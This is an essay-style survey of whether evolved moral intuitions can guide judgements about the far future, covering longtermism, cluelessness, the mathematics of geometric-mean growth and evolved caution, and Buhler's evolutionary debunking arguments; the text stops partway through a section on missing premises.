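# Whether evolved moral intuitions are reliable guides to the long-term future

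## Moral intuitions, natural selection and judgements about the far future

Some choices that people make now may affect others who will live thousands or even millions of years later. The evidence does not settle whether such a choice will make the far future better or worse, so philosophers who ask this question fall back on intuition. Natural selection helped shape human intuitions, and writers disagree about whether this is a reason to trust intuitions about the far future, a reason to distrust them, or irrelevant. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who spends money on preventing human extinction for the sake of future generations relies partly on such intuitions.

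### Intuitions and judgement calls

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from other beliefs. People who see bullies beating a child, for example, judge it wrong without reasoning their way to that view. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what kind of mental state this is. Clavien and FitzGerald, in *The evolution of moral intuitions and their feeling of rightness*, sort the existing accounts by whether they treat intuitions as beliefs, as emotional responses, or as "seemings", like the way a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. The stick still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and moral intuitions can persist in the same way. A Canadian on holiday in Spain may know that local custom does not require a tip and still feel that leaving without one is wrong.

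Clavien and FitzGerald propose that an intuition combines an evaluation with a feeling of rightness, which discourages further thought. The feeling doesn't guarantee that the intuition is correct. In a puzzle they borrow from the psychologist Valerie Thompson, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long a hundred machines need to make a hundred widgets. Most people immediately think of a hundred minutes, but the answer is five. Anyone can discover the mistake in this case by doing the calculation.

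A judgement call is an intuition that a person uses to weigh considerations against one another, and that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. For example, a funder with $20 billion could buy medicines and mosquito nets, whose benefits researchers have measured, or pay for a system to deflect asteroids. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites an estimate that a system at that price would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If the funder chooses the asteroid system, some people will die whom the medicines would have saved, and very probably there will have been no such asteroid to deflect.

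Evidence can inform a good part of the funder's decision, including what the system costs and how many lives mosquito nets save. It does not show how good the lives of people in the far future would be, how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, or whether anything is lost when happy people never come to exist. The funder has to make judgement calls on each of these questions, and again when combining the answers into a single verdict. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, suggests that two experts who had considered all the same arguments could still disagree about the long-run value of reducing extinction risk, simply because they weighed the arguments differently.

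### What it means for an intuition to have evolved

Natural selection can act on a psychological disposition as it can on a bodily trait. Individuals have to differ in the disposition, children have to resemble their parents in it to some extent, and the difference has to affect how many descendants people leave. A heritable disposition tends to become more common if it has higher fitness, which means that its carriers are expected to contribute more to later generations. Clavien and FitzGerald mention food aversion. People who could no longer stand the taste of something that had made them ill ate less poison, even if they knew no toxicology. The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides and colleagues apply the same approach to the mind in general, and write that its information-processing systems "evolved to solve problems of survival and reproduction". Koon describes recent empirical work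 which suggests that selection favoured moral instincts chiefly because they helped prehistoric people to cooperate.

Culture and learning also strongly shape moral intuitions. The Canadian's discomfort in the Spanish restaurant comes from growing up among people who tip, and moral norms vary widely between and within cultures. Clavien and FitzGerald imagine two people, Aaron and Sabrina, who argue about immigration. Sabrina dismisses Aaron's intuitions as the product of a left-wing family. She knows that her own come from a conservative one, but this hardly troubles her because she feels lucky to have grown up with the right values. Selection may have given both of them the capacity to absorb the norms around them and hold them with conviction, while their families determined which norms those were.

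Natural selection explains some moral intuitions more than others. It probably explains much of a parent's urge to protect a small child. An opinion about asteroid defence owes more to books, arguments and friends, though it may well draw on evolved feelings too, such as fear of death or care for offspring. Anyone who argues from the evolutionary origin of an intuition about the far future therefore has to say how much of that intuition selection explains.

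### The longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future have particular moral importance. Greaves and colleagues defend a strong version, on which an action's long-run effects are, in many situations, its most important feature. They are willing to count the long run as starting a century from now.

Their argument starts with an estimate of how many people will live in the future. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, and ten billion people live in each century, then the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10 million centuries × 10 billion, or 100 trillion. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, so a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

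Greaves and colleagues add the moral claim that the date of a benefit or harm makes no difference to its importance. They think it is clear that we should spare two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person in ten years, if the choice has no other effects.

This matters only if people can predictably influence the far future. Greaves and colleagues argue that they can, comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind makes the ball's position hard to forecast until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is like the hole, because the world would remain in that state once it entered it. Someone who makes extinction less likely therefore changes the far future in a lasting way, even if they cannot forecast anything else about it. Existential risk is a wider category that includes both the risk of human extinction and the risk of a permanent, drastic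 loss of humanity's prospects.

The asteroid system adds one in two million to the chance that the 100 trillion people will exist. In expectation, that is equivalent to saving 50 million lives, at a cost to the funder of $400 each.

Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on moral assumptions. Some people think morality requires making lives go well but gives no reason to create more good lives. Others give suffering more weight than happiness, or fear that future lives will be bad on the whole. On any of these views, extinction might be a small loss, or none. Greaves and colleagues reply that people with such views should still be longtermists, since they can try to influence other lasting conditions, such as the climate or the values of advanced AI systems. The arithmetic can't settle whether extra future lives are good, because it multiplies whatever value the funder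 has already given to an average future life. If that value is negative, the 50 million extra lives make the outcome worse. Optimistic longtermism is the view that reducing existential risk, or making the future larger, is good in the long run.

### Lenman's argument that long-run effects are hidden

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on how good its consequences are, on the grounds that people know almost nothing about the long-run effects of their actions. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, adapts one of Lenman's examples. Many centuries ago, a doctor saves the life of a pregnant woman, which looks plainly good, but she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

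An ordinary act can change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds, and they in turn delay others. Somewhere that day, a couple conceives a child slightly later than they otherwise would have, so a different sperm reaches the egg and a different person is born. Everything that person does, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of the pause.

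MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Many of the most important human actions, and a great many trivial ones, change who will exist later. People can foresee only a tiny fraction of the actual effects. If rightness depends on actual effects, hardly anyone can tell whether any action was right, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. But people can tell that the Holocaust was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

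Chappell thinks this last step fails. Someone who must pull a lever left or right to save the world, with no idea which way is correct, is in a bad position, but the fate of the world still matters. Greaves adds that non-consequentialists face the difficulty too, since every plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Even if Lenman's conclusion about consequentialism is wrong, the ignorance he described remains.

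The number of people whose identity the pause affects grows from one generation to the next, so Greaves finds it implausible that remote effects fade away like ripples on a pond, the view that G. E. Moore suggested and J. J. C. Smart maintained. Good and bad surprises also cancel out only in part. If each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal chances and independently of the others, the theory of random walks implies that the total's average distance from zero after *n* effects is proportional to the square root of *n*. That distance is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. It keeps growing, and it soon exceeds any benefit to the old lady.

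### Simple and complex cluelessness

These claims are about what will actually happen, and Greaves argues that the conclusion is different for what a person can reasonably expect. Moving a hand might set off a chain of events that ends in a hurricane in Bangladesh, but keeping it still might do so too, through an equally plausible chain. A person with no reason to favour either story should give the two equal probability, so they cancel out in the comparison of expected values. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless, because the person can still choose on the basis of the foreseeable effects.

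Greaves's reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which a rational person gives the same probability to each of several mutually exclusive possibilities if the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and an onlooker knows only that each cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects the principle. Greaves replies that the contradictions show only that it needs limits. People rely on some form of it when they think about a coin toss or interpret a medical trial, and the two hurricane stories mirror each other so exactly that it plainly applies to them.

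Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, reaches a similar verdict with a different argument. Friederich argues that the hand movement leads to the hurricane only because countless other details happen to be in place, so singling out the hand as the cause is arbitrary. By contrast, Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

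People face complex cluelessness when they have systematic reasons on both sides of a question about long-run effects but no principled way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets prevent children's deaths, which affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that the world is overpopulated, so that additional people make things worse, and that it is underpopulated, so that they make things better. The effect on population may matter far more than the benefit to the children themselves, and it is unclear whether that effect is good or bad.

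The unknown effects cannot be assumed to cancel in this case. In the hurricane example, each possible chain of events is matched by another that differs only in which action starts it. The arguments for overpopulation and for underpopulation do not match in this way, because they concern different things and rest on different evidence. Being unable to tell which is stronger does not show that they are equally strong. Even if harm and benefit each had a probability of exactly one half, the expected effect would be zero only if they were also exactly equal in size, and the evidence gives no reason to expect that.

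Chappell is less worried in practice. Saving a child has a visible expected benefit of one life, and he thinks it reasonable to keep that estimate until a sceptic produces a better one. Friederich points out that some of the suspected side effects can be studied. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether bed nets breed resistant mosquitoes, distort local markets or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

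There is much less evidence about programmes to prevent extinction. Friederich argues that these programmes are also prone to complex cluelessness. Cuts in nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, and scientists who study dangerous pathogens to prepare for pandemics could cause an outbreak. If Friederich is right, the funder cannot avoid the problem by switching from mosquito nets to preventing extinction. Greaves remains unsure how serious the problem is, since choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to make these decisions.

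### Ranges of probability and outcomes that nobody has imagined

Uncertainty is deep when the evidence justifies no single set of probabilities or values. Many theorists of rational choice recommend settling on a number anyway and acting on it. Greaves explores an alternative called an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a range of probabilities instead of one number. For example, most people will say that a coin has a 50% probability of landing heads, but a careful person asked whether a larger population would improve the next million years might say only that the probability is between 30% and 70%.

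Complex cluelessness then means that the asteroid system has a higher expected value than the alternative on some of the probabilities that the funder's evidence allows, and a lower one on others. This differs from a tie, in which the funder could pick either option without regret, because the funder has no reason to think that the options are equally good. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) combines deep uncertainty with a permissive rule, on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. Mogensen concludes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, rank good causes in many ways that are in tension with apparently reasonable assumptions about rational choice.

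Even giving an outcome a range of probabilities requires having thought of it. Unawareness means not having conceived of some relevant outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. A statesman in 1800 could not have given nuclear war any probability, because nobody had the idea. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people today are in the same position towards many possible futures. He doubts that an intuitive comparison of two strategies can account for such unknown factors precisely enough to be useful.

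### Three positions on evolved intuitions

The funder still has to choose, and the choice will depend on judgement calls. Someone who trusts those judgements can appeal to the survival argument, according to which evolved intuitions deserve trust on long-run questions because selection favoured dispositions to accept short-term costs for better odds of lasting survival. Buhler makes an evolutionary debunking argument against optimistic longtermism, which could be a reason to distrust them. A debunking argument of this kind concludes that a belief lacks justification because selection produced it for reasons unconnected with its truth. Chappell replies to Buhler that people should assess such intuitions on their merits, whatever their origin.

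## The case for trust: intuitions as tested rules for survival

People who trust evolved intuitions about the far future can treat them as rules that a very long series of lives has tested. Rules that led to ruin disappeared along with the people who followed them, so the rules that remain should be good at avoiding ruin. In steps, the survival argument goes as follows:

1. Lineages multiply. The size of each generation is the size of the previous one times the number of surviving offspring per member.
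2. A single generation with no surviving offspring ends a lineage, however well the earlier generations did.
3. Selection therefore favours dispositions to pay short-term costs in order to avoid ruin.
4. Some moral intuitions are among these dispositions.
5. Those intuitions therefore carry information about long-run survival that explicit models lack.

Parts of the survival argument appear in evolutionary biology, economics, popular writing about risk and online discussion, but nobody seems to have combined them into a defence of moral intuitions about the far future. Buhler, who argues for distrust, comes close to stating it while looking for objections. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* considers the idea that correct judgements about the far future are a by-product of traits that selection favoured for other reasons, but finds it doubtful. Buhler's *Optimistic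 Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* asks optimistic longtermists to show that their judgement calls come from a reliable source, such as selection that directly or indirectly favoured correct long-run beliefs. The survival argument is meant to provide an indirect source of this kind.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, defends a related claim about rationality in general in his online notebook, *Opacity*. He thinks psychologists often call a habit irrational because they apply probability theory incompletely, or look at the individual and ignore the group. In his view, whatever lets the things that are supposed to survive do so is rational. Econlib's *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing* quotes his account of how this works, in which people learn rather little from mistakes, but the system they belong to learns by eliminating those prone to certain kinds of mistake.

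According to a column in the Malay Mail (2018), Taleb uses an example from the geographer Jared Diamond, who admired the "constructive paranoia" of people he worked with in New Guinea. They refused to camp under a dead tree, although it would almost certainly stand until morning. This was a good rule, though they followed it without calculating the risk. If the tree has a one in a thousand chance of falling each night, a person who sleeps under such trees for a thousand nights has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

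Taleb also applies the idea to inherited customs. Athenarium's *The intellectual yet idiot* quotes his remark that religion "exists to enforce tail risk management across generations" (a tail risk is a rare disaster). Athenarium then asks whose risk a custom manages. This is a serious problem for Taleb, because a custom can last by protecting the people who enforce it while harming everyone else. It can also last because it does too little harm to disappear. A rule's survival is some evidence that it works, but the evidence is much stronger when people also know what the rule protects against and what happened to those who broke it.

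### Why the average can mislead

The first three steps rest on a piece of mathematics. Suppose that a type of organism starts with one member, and that each member leaves *m*₁ offspring in the first generation, *m*₂ in the second, and so on. After *t* generations the number of members is

*N* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₜ*

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *N* = ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *mₜ*

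If good and bad generations come at random with fixed probabilities, the law of large numbers applies to this sum. Over many generations, the average of the logarithms settles near its expected value, E[ln *m*]. The type therefore tends to grow by a factor of

*G* = exp(E[ln *m*])

per generation. This number is the geometric mean of *m*, and geometric mean growth is the long-run growth rate of a quantity that multiplies each generation. When *m* has two equally likely values, *G* is the square root of their product. If *m* has any chance of being zero, *G* is zero.

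Three imaginary types show how far the geometric mean can depart from the ordinary average. The figures ignore limits on food and land.

| Type | Offspring per member in each generation | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 2 | 2 | 2 | About 1 million |
| B | 4 or 0.5, with equal chance | 2.25 | 1.41 | Typically about 1,000 |
| C | 3, with a 1% chance that the whole type dies out | 2.97 | 0 | About 3.5 billion (82% chance) or none (18%) |

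Type B has higher average growth per generation than type A, but after twenty generations it typically has about a thousandth of A's numbers. A doubles every generation, while B quadruples in a good generation and halves in a bad one. A typical run has ten good generations and ten bad ones. Each pair of one good and one bad generation doubles B, so B doubles ten times over the run and A doubles twenty times.

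B's average across all possible runs is about 11 million, ten times A's total, but it comes from a few extremely lucky runs. To overtake A, B needs at least 14 good generations out of 20, which has about a 6% chance. Over 100 generations it needs at least 67 good ones, and the chance falls below one in two thousand. These figures assume that all members of B have good and bad generations at the same time. If each member's luck were separate, a large B population would grow at close to its ordinary average.

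After 20 generations, Type C will very probably be far ahead of the other types. But it has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500, while Type A will still exist.

The expected number of C's descendants still stays above A's for ever, because C's population becomes enormous in the rare runs in which it survives. Someone who maximised the expected number of descendants would choose C over A in every generation and would almost certainly end up with none. The asteroid calculation in the longtermist case also uses expected numbers, but there the result agrees with evolved caution, since both favour making extinction less likely. Expected numbers and evolved caution conflict when a policy offers a larger population but repeatedly exposes everyone to a small risk. The survival argument is then a reason to side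 with people who find the policy reckless, even if the expected population is larger under it.

The same arithmetic gives the best support for step 5. Suppose a kind of disaster strikes once in a thousand generations, or about every 25,000 years. No one could estimate its frequency from personal experience, and a model based on a century of records would probably leave it out. But over 8,000 generations, or roughly 200,000 years, a type that cannot survive the disaster has only about a one in three thousand chance of lasting. A disposition that protects its carriers from the disaster could therefore have become common, even though hardly anyone who had it ever saw the disaster happen. This shows only that selection could have stored such information, because the survivors we all descend from may have been lucky rather than cautious.

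### A model of evolved caution

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, apply this mathematics to human choices. They begin with herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds there grow three times as fast as camel herds, even after drought deaths, yet the herders prefer to keep both animals and shift towards camels as they become richer. Earlier research found that a household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels, had nearly a 70% chance of surviving in the long term, compared with 0.4% for a household with only goats. A household has to eat every year, so a surplus in a good year can't make up for starvation in a bad one.

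Nobody can aim at fitness directly, because its effects take longer than a lifetime to appear. People respond instead to things they can learn from within their own lives, such as hunger, a feeling of security or love for their children. Price and Jones compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics. An employer who cannot supervise every task, for example, must use incentives to get employees to do roughly what the employer wants. Hunger and parental love similarly lead people to do roughly what increases fitness.

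The model has three levels. At the bottom, individuals choose between options that give uncertain amounts of food or other resources. Those resources affect an individual's chance of surviving at each age and how many children they have. Survival and fertility determine how fast the lineage grows in the long run. Price and Jones assume that individuals judge an option by the average survival or fertility it offers, which is much easier to estimate than its effect on distant descendants.

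Judging by averages overrates risky options. For a population with a single age group and small fluctuations between generations, the long-run growth rate is approximately

ln *μ* − *σ*²/2*μ*²

where *μ* is the average number of offspring and *σ*² is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. For example, a type that leaves 1.8 or 2.2 offspring with equal chance has an average of 2 but grows by a factor of only about 1.99. Price and Jones use a more general formula for populations with several age groups. In both versions fluctuation always lowers growth, so of two options with the same average, the steadier one leads to higher fitness.

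Individuals can correct for this by giving good outcomes less weight than their true probabilities and bad outcomes more. Price and Jones describe this correction using rank-dependent expected utility, a theory from economics. In this theory, a person ranks the outcomes from best to worst and adjusts the probability of doing at least as well as each one. A pessimist lowers these probabilities or leaves them unchanged. Someone who weights Type B's two outcomes equally values the gamble at 2.25 and prefers it to A. But someone who gives the good outcome a weight of about 26% instead of 50% values it at 1.41, its true long-run growth factor, and prefers A.

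Price and Jones show that, on their assumptions, some pessimism is best in every environment that fluctuates, though how much depends on the environment. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for “irrational” decisions*, Jones attributes the result to a "general aversion to zeros". People should undervalue long shots that could bring large gains and overestimate the likelihood of rare disasters. Very poor people should be especially cautious, because they are closest to losing everything. Some economists had expected the reverse, reasoning that the poorest people have little to lose and need a large gain to escape poverty.

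All this comes from a model, not an experiment, and the model does not cover moral judgement. In August 2020 Price and Jones were still planning to test it with games in which the players' payoffs multiply over time. Existing gambling experiments fit it only partly. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that in many of them, people give too much weight to probabilities below about 35% and too little to higher ones. That pattern would make people fear rare disasters, as the model predicts, but also overvalue lottery tickets. Price and Jones reply that such experiments mix people's attitudes to probability with their attitudes to larger and smaller sums. Other models give different results, and the simulations in *Evolutionary selection pressures* produced a preference for risk. Step 3 is therefore a reasonable prediction about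 many environments, but not an established fact about human psychology.

Price has extended the idea to the whole species. He told the Santa Fe Institute, where he works, that people should probably deal with climate change because nobody knows how several of its dangers might combine, and because the success of the species matters far more than slightly more efficient growth over the next five years. His conclusion is close to that of the survival argument, but he bases it on multiplication and not on moral intuitions. Someone who understands the mathematics can be cautious for the same reason, so evolved intuitions add something only if they reflect dangers that the person's model omits.

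### Instincts for cooperation

Step 4 requires a connection between caution and morality, which is easiest to see in family duties. Many people believe they owe more to their relatives than to strangers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that this intuition comes partly from an evolved tendency to favour kin. A parent who feels obliged to feed the children first gives up food now and makes it less likely that the family line will end.

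In 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo defended cooperative instincts in a discussion of *What is integral altruism?*, a post about a new movement for people who want to improve the world but find effective altruism too narrow. Ngo begins with someone who wants their own life to go well. Evolution has given this person instinctive responses, such as disgust at certain foods and anger at certain behaviour. Ngo thinks that people should often follow such responses, and that doing so can be rational even if they don't know what the responses are for or how they work. Someone living a thousand years ago, who knew nothing about evolution, could still have trusted that some process had made their body and mind function well.

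He then considers someone who wants humanity's future to go well and has cooperative instincts, including one towards honesty. Ngo thinks it reasonable to expect that, other things being equal, following these instincts will help people cooperate and avoid conflict. He compares the person to a part that can do well by playing its role in a larger agent too complicated for it to understand. For instance, an employee who keeps honest accounts can be confident of helping the firm without knowing its strategy. Ngo adds that his case doesn't depend on evolution, since people also learn useful intuitions. His argument can therefore cover norms that people absorb from their culture, which the survival argument, as stated in the five steps, leaves out.

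People who explicitly calculate the effects of an act can easily miss the value of a cooperative norm. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* gives the example of a community that shares a supply of clean water and has no other easy way to get rid of its rubbish. Each member can reason that a little more pollution will make no difference, but if everyone reasons like this, they ruin the supply. A member who simply feels that it is wrong to foul the water does better for the community than one who calculates the effects of a single bag of rubbish. Similarly, one lie may do no visible damage, but general dishonesty destroys the trust on which cooperation depends.

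DiGiovanni replies to Ngo that people have reason to trust instincts where feedback has corrected them, but that there is no such feedback about effects on the far future. Ngo answers that individuals have always had to make some decisions without precedent, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s. Ngo adds that some process also shaped cooperative instincts to help groups work together.

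Even if Ngo is right about that, his examples mostly concern how to pursue a goal. A funder who trusts the instinct for honesty will not exaggerate the danger from asteroids to raise money. But that instinct doesn't help the funder decide whether to buy an asteroid system or mosquito nets, or whether a future with more people in it is better than one with fewer. Ngo's argument is strong support for honesty as a long-run policy but much weaker support for optimistic longtermism.

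### Rules of thumb that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends intuitive reasoning in a similar way. He calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, even if it looks crude beside the rules of logic or probability. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant. This rule ignores wind, spin and the ball's initial speed, but it brings the fielder to the right place.

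Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe an experiment that shows how much the surroundings can matter. Researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 18% of participants came close to it, and 45% said 95%.

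Gigerenzer argues that people in ancestral environments encountered probabilities as counts of events they had experienced, such as 3 successful hunts out of 20, rather than as percentages. Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby therefore rewrote the problem using counts. In their version, one in every thousand Americans has the disease, everyone who has it tests positive, and so do 50 out of every thousand healthy people. Participants had to say how many of the people who test positive have the disease. The answer is about one in 51, again 2%, and this time 76% of participants got it right.

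A capacity that seems badly defective in one setting can thus work well in another that is closer to the one it evolved in. This helps the survival argument against critics who cite laboratory errors as proof that intuitions about risk are worthless. But Samuels and colleagues point out that evolutionary psychologists and their opponents agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and that both accept that people regularly make mistakes on many probability problems. The asteroid funder also has to think about a change from one in a million to one in two million. Rewriting these figures as counts would not help much, because nobody has seen a million centuries.

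### When to presume that an evolved design is wise

Some evolved dispositions deserve more deference than others, so a defender of trust needs a way to tell them apart. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* that might help, although they designed it for enhancements to the human body and brain, such as drugs that improve memory. For each proposed enhancement, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" According to the article *Evolution heuristic*, there is a presumption against the change if nobody can answer.

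In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) compare the test to the writer G. K. Chesterton's principle that a reformer who sees no use for a fence should find out why it is there before taking it down. They treat evolution as a wise engineer, though they don't think it is one, because doing so makes people look for the specific ways in which the comparison fails.

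Bostrom and Sandberg describe three ways to meet the challenge. The first is to show that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce. Now that food is plentiful in rich countries, a treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories could be worthwhile. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists poorly understand its other functions.

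An enhancement can also meet the challenge if it depends on tools or materials that evolution did not have. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, since evolution has often achieved with simple means what engineers cannot yet do with advanced ones. Finally, an enhancement can meet the challenge if people want something other than what selection favoured. A mediocre technician who could never build a car might still turn one into a device that collects rainwater better than the original car did.

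The test also applies to ways of thinking. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* uses it to assess methods that are supposed to improve reasoning, and it can also assess proposals to overrule a moral intuition. Suppose the funder feels strongly that nobody should gamble with humanity's survival for faster growth. An adviser recommends ignoring the feeling and following expected values, which would favour type C over type A. If this method leads to better decisions, the adviser should be able to explain why people did not evolve to use it. The figures for type C suggest that lineages that used it tended to die out, so in this case the presumption supports the intuition.

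The test gives less support to another common feeling, that a danger centuries away deserves little attention. The adviser can fairly point out that prehistoric people could do nothing about an asteroid, so worrying about one would have wasted effort they needed for food and children. A funder with telescopes and rockets may be able to do something. The funder can therefore accept the test and still discount this feeling, even if it is as old and strong as the reluctance to gamble with survival.

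Both cases assume that the funder wants humanity to last. If the funder cares mainly about how happy or unhappy future people will be, the adviser can say that selection favoured leaving descendants whether or not they were happy. Bostrom and Sandberg's presumption would then give the funder no reason to trust an evolved intuition that a longer or larger future is better.

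## The case for distrust: selection never rewarded correct judgements about the far future

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it is hard to see how it could have favoured people who judged correctly whether the distant future would be good. Jim Buhler drew two arguments from this in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. His general argument, in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, is that nobody is justified in holding a definite belief about which actions improve the far future. His selective argument, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, concerns only the belief that reducing existential risk is good in the long run, which he suggests people may hold because selection favoured having children and wanting to stay alive.

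Selection did not make people good judges of the far future, and the general argument depends on this. The selective argument depends on a different claim, that selection biased them, which may be true. Evidence could therefore refute one argument without affecting the other.

### The general argument

In outline, the general argument runs:

1. Beliefs about which actions make the far future better depend decisively on judgement calls (the judgement-call premise).
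2. Selection never worked, even indirectly, against people who make these judgement calls wrongly (the selection premise).
3. So people should be agnostic about which actions longtermism recommends.

The conclusion applies to pessimists as well as optimists. Someone who would welcome human extinction because it would prevent a great deal of suffering also relies on judgement calls about the far future. If the argument works, that person is as unjustified as the funder who buys the asteroid system.

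To defend the judgement-call premise, Buhler lists fifteen questions that affect whether preventing extinction is good overall. Will people stop farming animals that have miserable lives? If they settle other planets, will they take wildlife with them, and do wild animals have good lives? Can digital minds have feelings? If humanity dies out, will another civilisation take its place, and will it behave better or worse? The list ends with possibilities nobody has thought of and the problem of weighing all the answers together. Buhler thinks it is clear that nobody can answer all these questions without judgement calls.

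In January 2026 a commenter objected that people who work on preventing extinction can ignore most of this, because they have a measurable problem, the probability of extinction, and look for ways to reduce it. But reducing that probability doesn't settle whether humanity's survival will be good for everyone it affects. The commenter added that survival at least keeps options open, and Buhler replied that this also requires a judgement call about what people will do with those options.

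Buhler also denies that the effects nobody can estimate will cancel out or follow the pattern of those people can estimate. He discusses an example from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, of starting fights with strangers in the street. Nearly every important consideration people can think of counts against it, so Tomasik expects most of the undiscovered ones to count against it too. Buhler replies that the considerations people have thought of are not a random sample. Because common sense already condemns street fights, people may find reasons against them more readily than reasons for them, though tribal instincts might have the opposite effect. Buhler argues that the usual objection to street fights has nothing to do with their total effects until the end of time, but he does not conclude that they are fine.

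The judgement-call premise is about people who want to do what is best for all sentient beings over the whole future, and it is convincing for them, but not every longtermist has that aim. David Manheim, commenting on *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, complained that Buhler assumes longtermists must be consequentialists. Someone could think, for instance, that each generation has a duty to pass on what it inherited, whatever the eventual balance of happiness and suffering. Buhler accepts that people who value humanity's existence for its own sake can escape the problem, but he thinks they then have to explain why it isn't arbitrary to value this regardless of how humanity treats other beings.

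### Could good judgement be a by-product?

Buhler expected more resistance to the selection premise and so answered several objections to it. One is that people who know how to shape the far future will have more lasting influence, so selection should have favoured them. Buhler replies that people can have lasting influence without improving the future. A conqueror whose laws last for a thousand years has shaped the future whether or not the laws are just. This reply also weakens the survival argument, since a disposition that helped family lines to last need not indicate how good later lives will be.

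Correct judgement might instead be a by-product of other useful traits. People can do algebra and play chess because both draw on general abilities that helped their distant ancestors survive, even though algebra and chess themselves did not. Buhler answers that this would only work if the traits that helped people survive and reproduce were systematically correlated with good judgement about the far future, which he thinks would be a lucky coincidence.

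A defender of trust can ask why people have any intuitions about such remote questions if those intuitions have no connection with the truth. Buhler compares this to the popular picture of aliens as small green creatures. One can doubt that selection favoured correct beliefs about aliens without knowing where the picture came from. He also suggests some possible sources for intuitions about the far future. Dispositions that worked in ancestral conditions might misfire in modern ones, or the intuitions might be an accident of evolution. Or optimism about humanity's future might have made people keener to survive and have children, an idea he developed three weeks later into the selective argument.

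The reply about coincidence is too strong for some of Buhler's fifteen questions. Comparing futures partly involves ordinary reasoning, such as noticing that a laboratory built to prevent pandemics could leak a virus, and Buhler agrees that selection favoured the ability to reason. The reply is much more convincing about weighing the answers. Chess players who misjudge a position lose the game, and checking usually reveals a mistake in algebra, but nobody finds out whether they gave the right weight to the suffering of wild animals on other planets.

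The selection premise is itself a claim about a remote subject, so it may seem to undermine itself if judgement calls on such subjects are unreliable. Buhler replies that assessing the premise takes only logic and a basic understanding of evolution. He writes that people who could not reason at a basic level died, whereas people with false beliefs about the far future did not.

The theory of evolution does not rule out that a trait that was useful for other reasons also improves judgement about the far future. Whether any trait does is a question about human psychology, and Buhler's doubt about the correlation is an estimate that others could reasonably dispute. Still, people who can't tell whether the selection premise is true also can't tell whether their own judgement calls are reliable, and that uncertainty is not a reason to trust them.

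### Two missing premises

Buhler wrote that he expected everyone to agree that his conclusion follows from his premises. Michael St. Jules disagreed in an early comment and pointed out two further premises the argument needs.

The case for distrust assumes that only selection could have made people good at judgement calls about the far future. Buhler acknowledged this assumption and suggested God as another possible source of the ability. Learning and culture are more ordinary possibilities. A good doctor's hunches, for example, come mostly from years of seeing which patients recovered, not from selection for medical skill.

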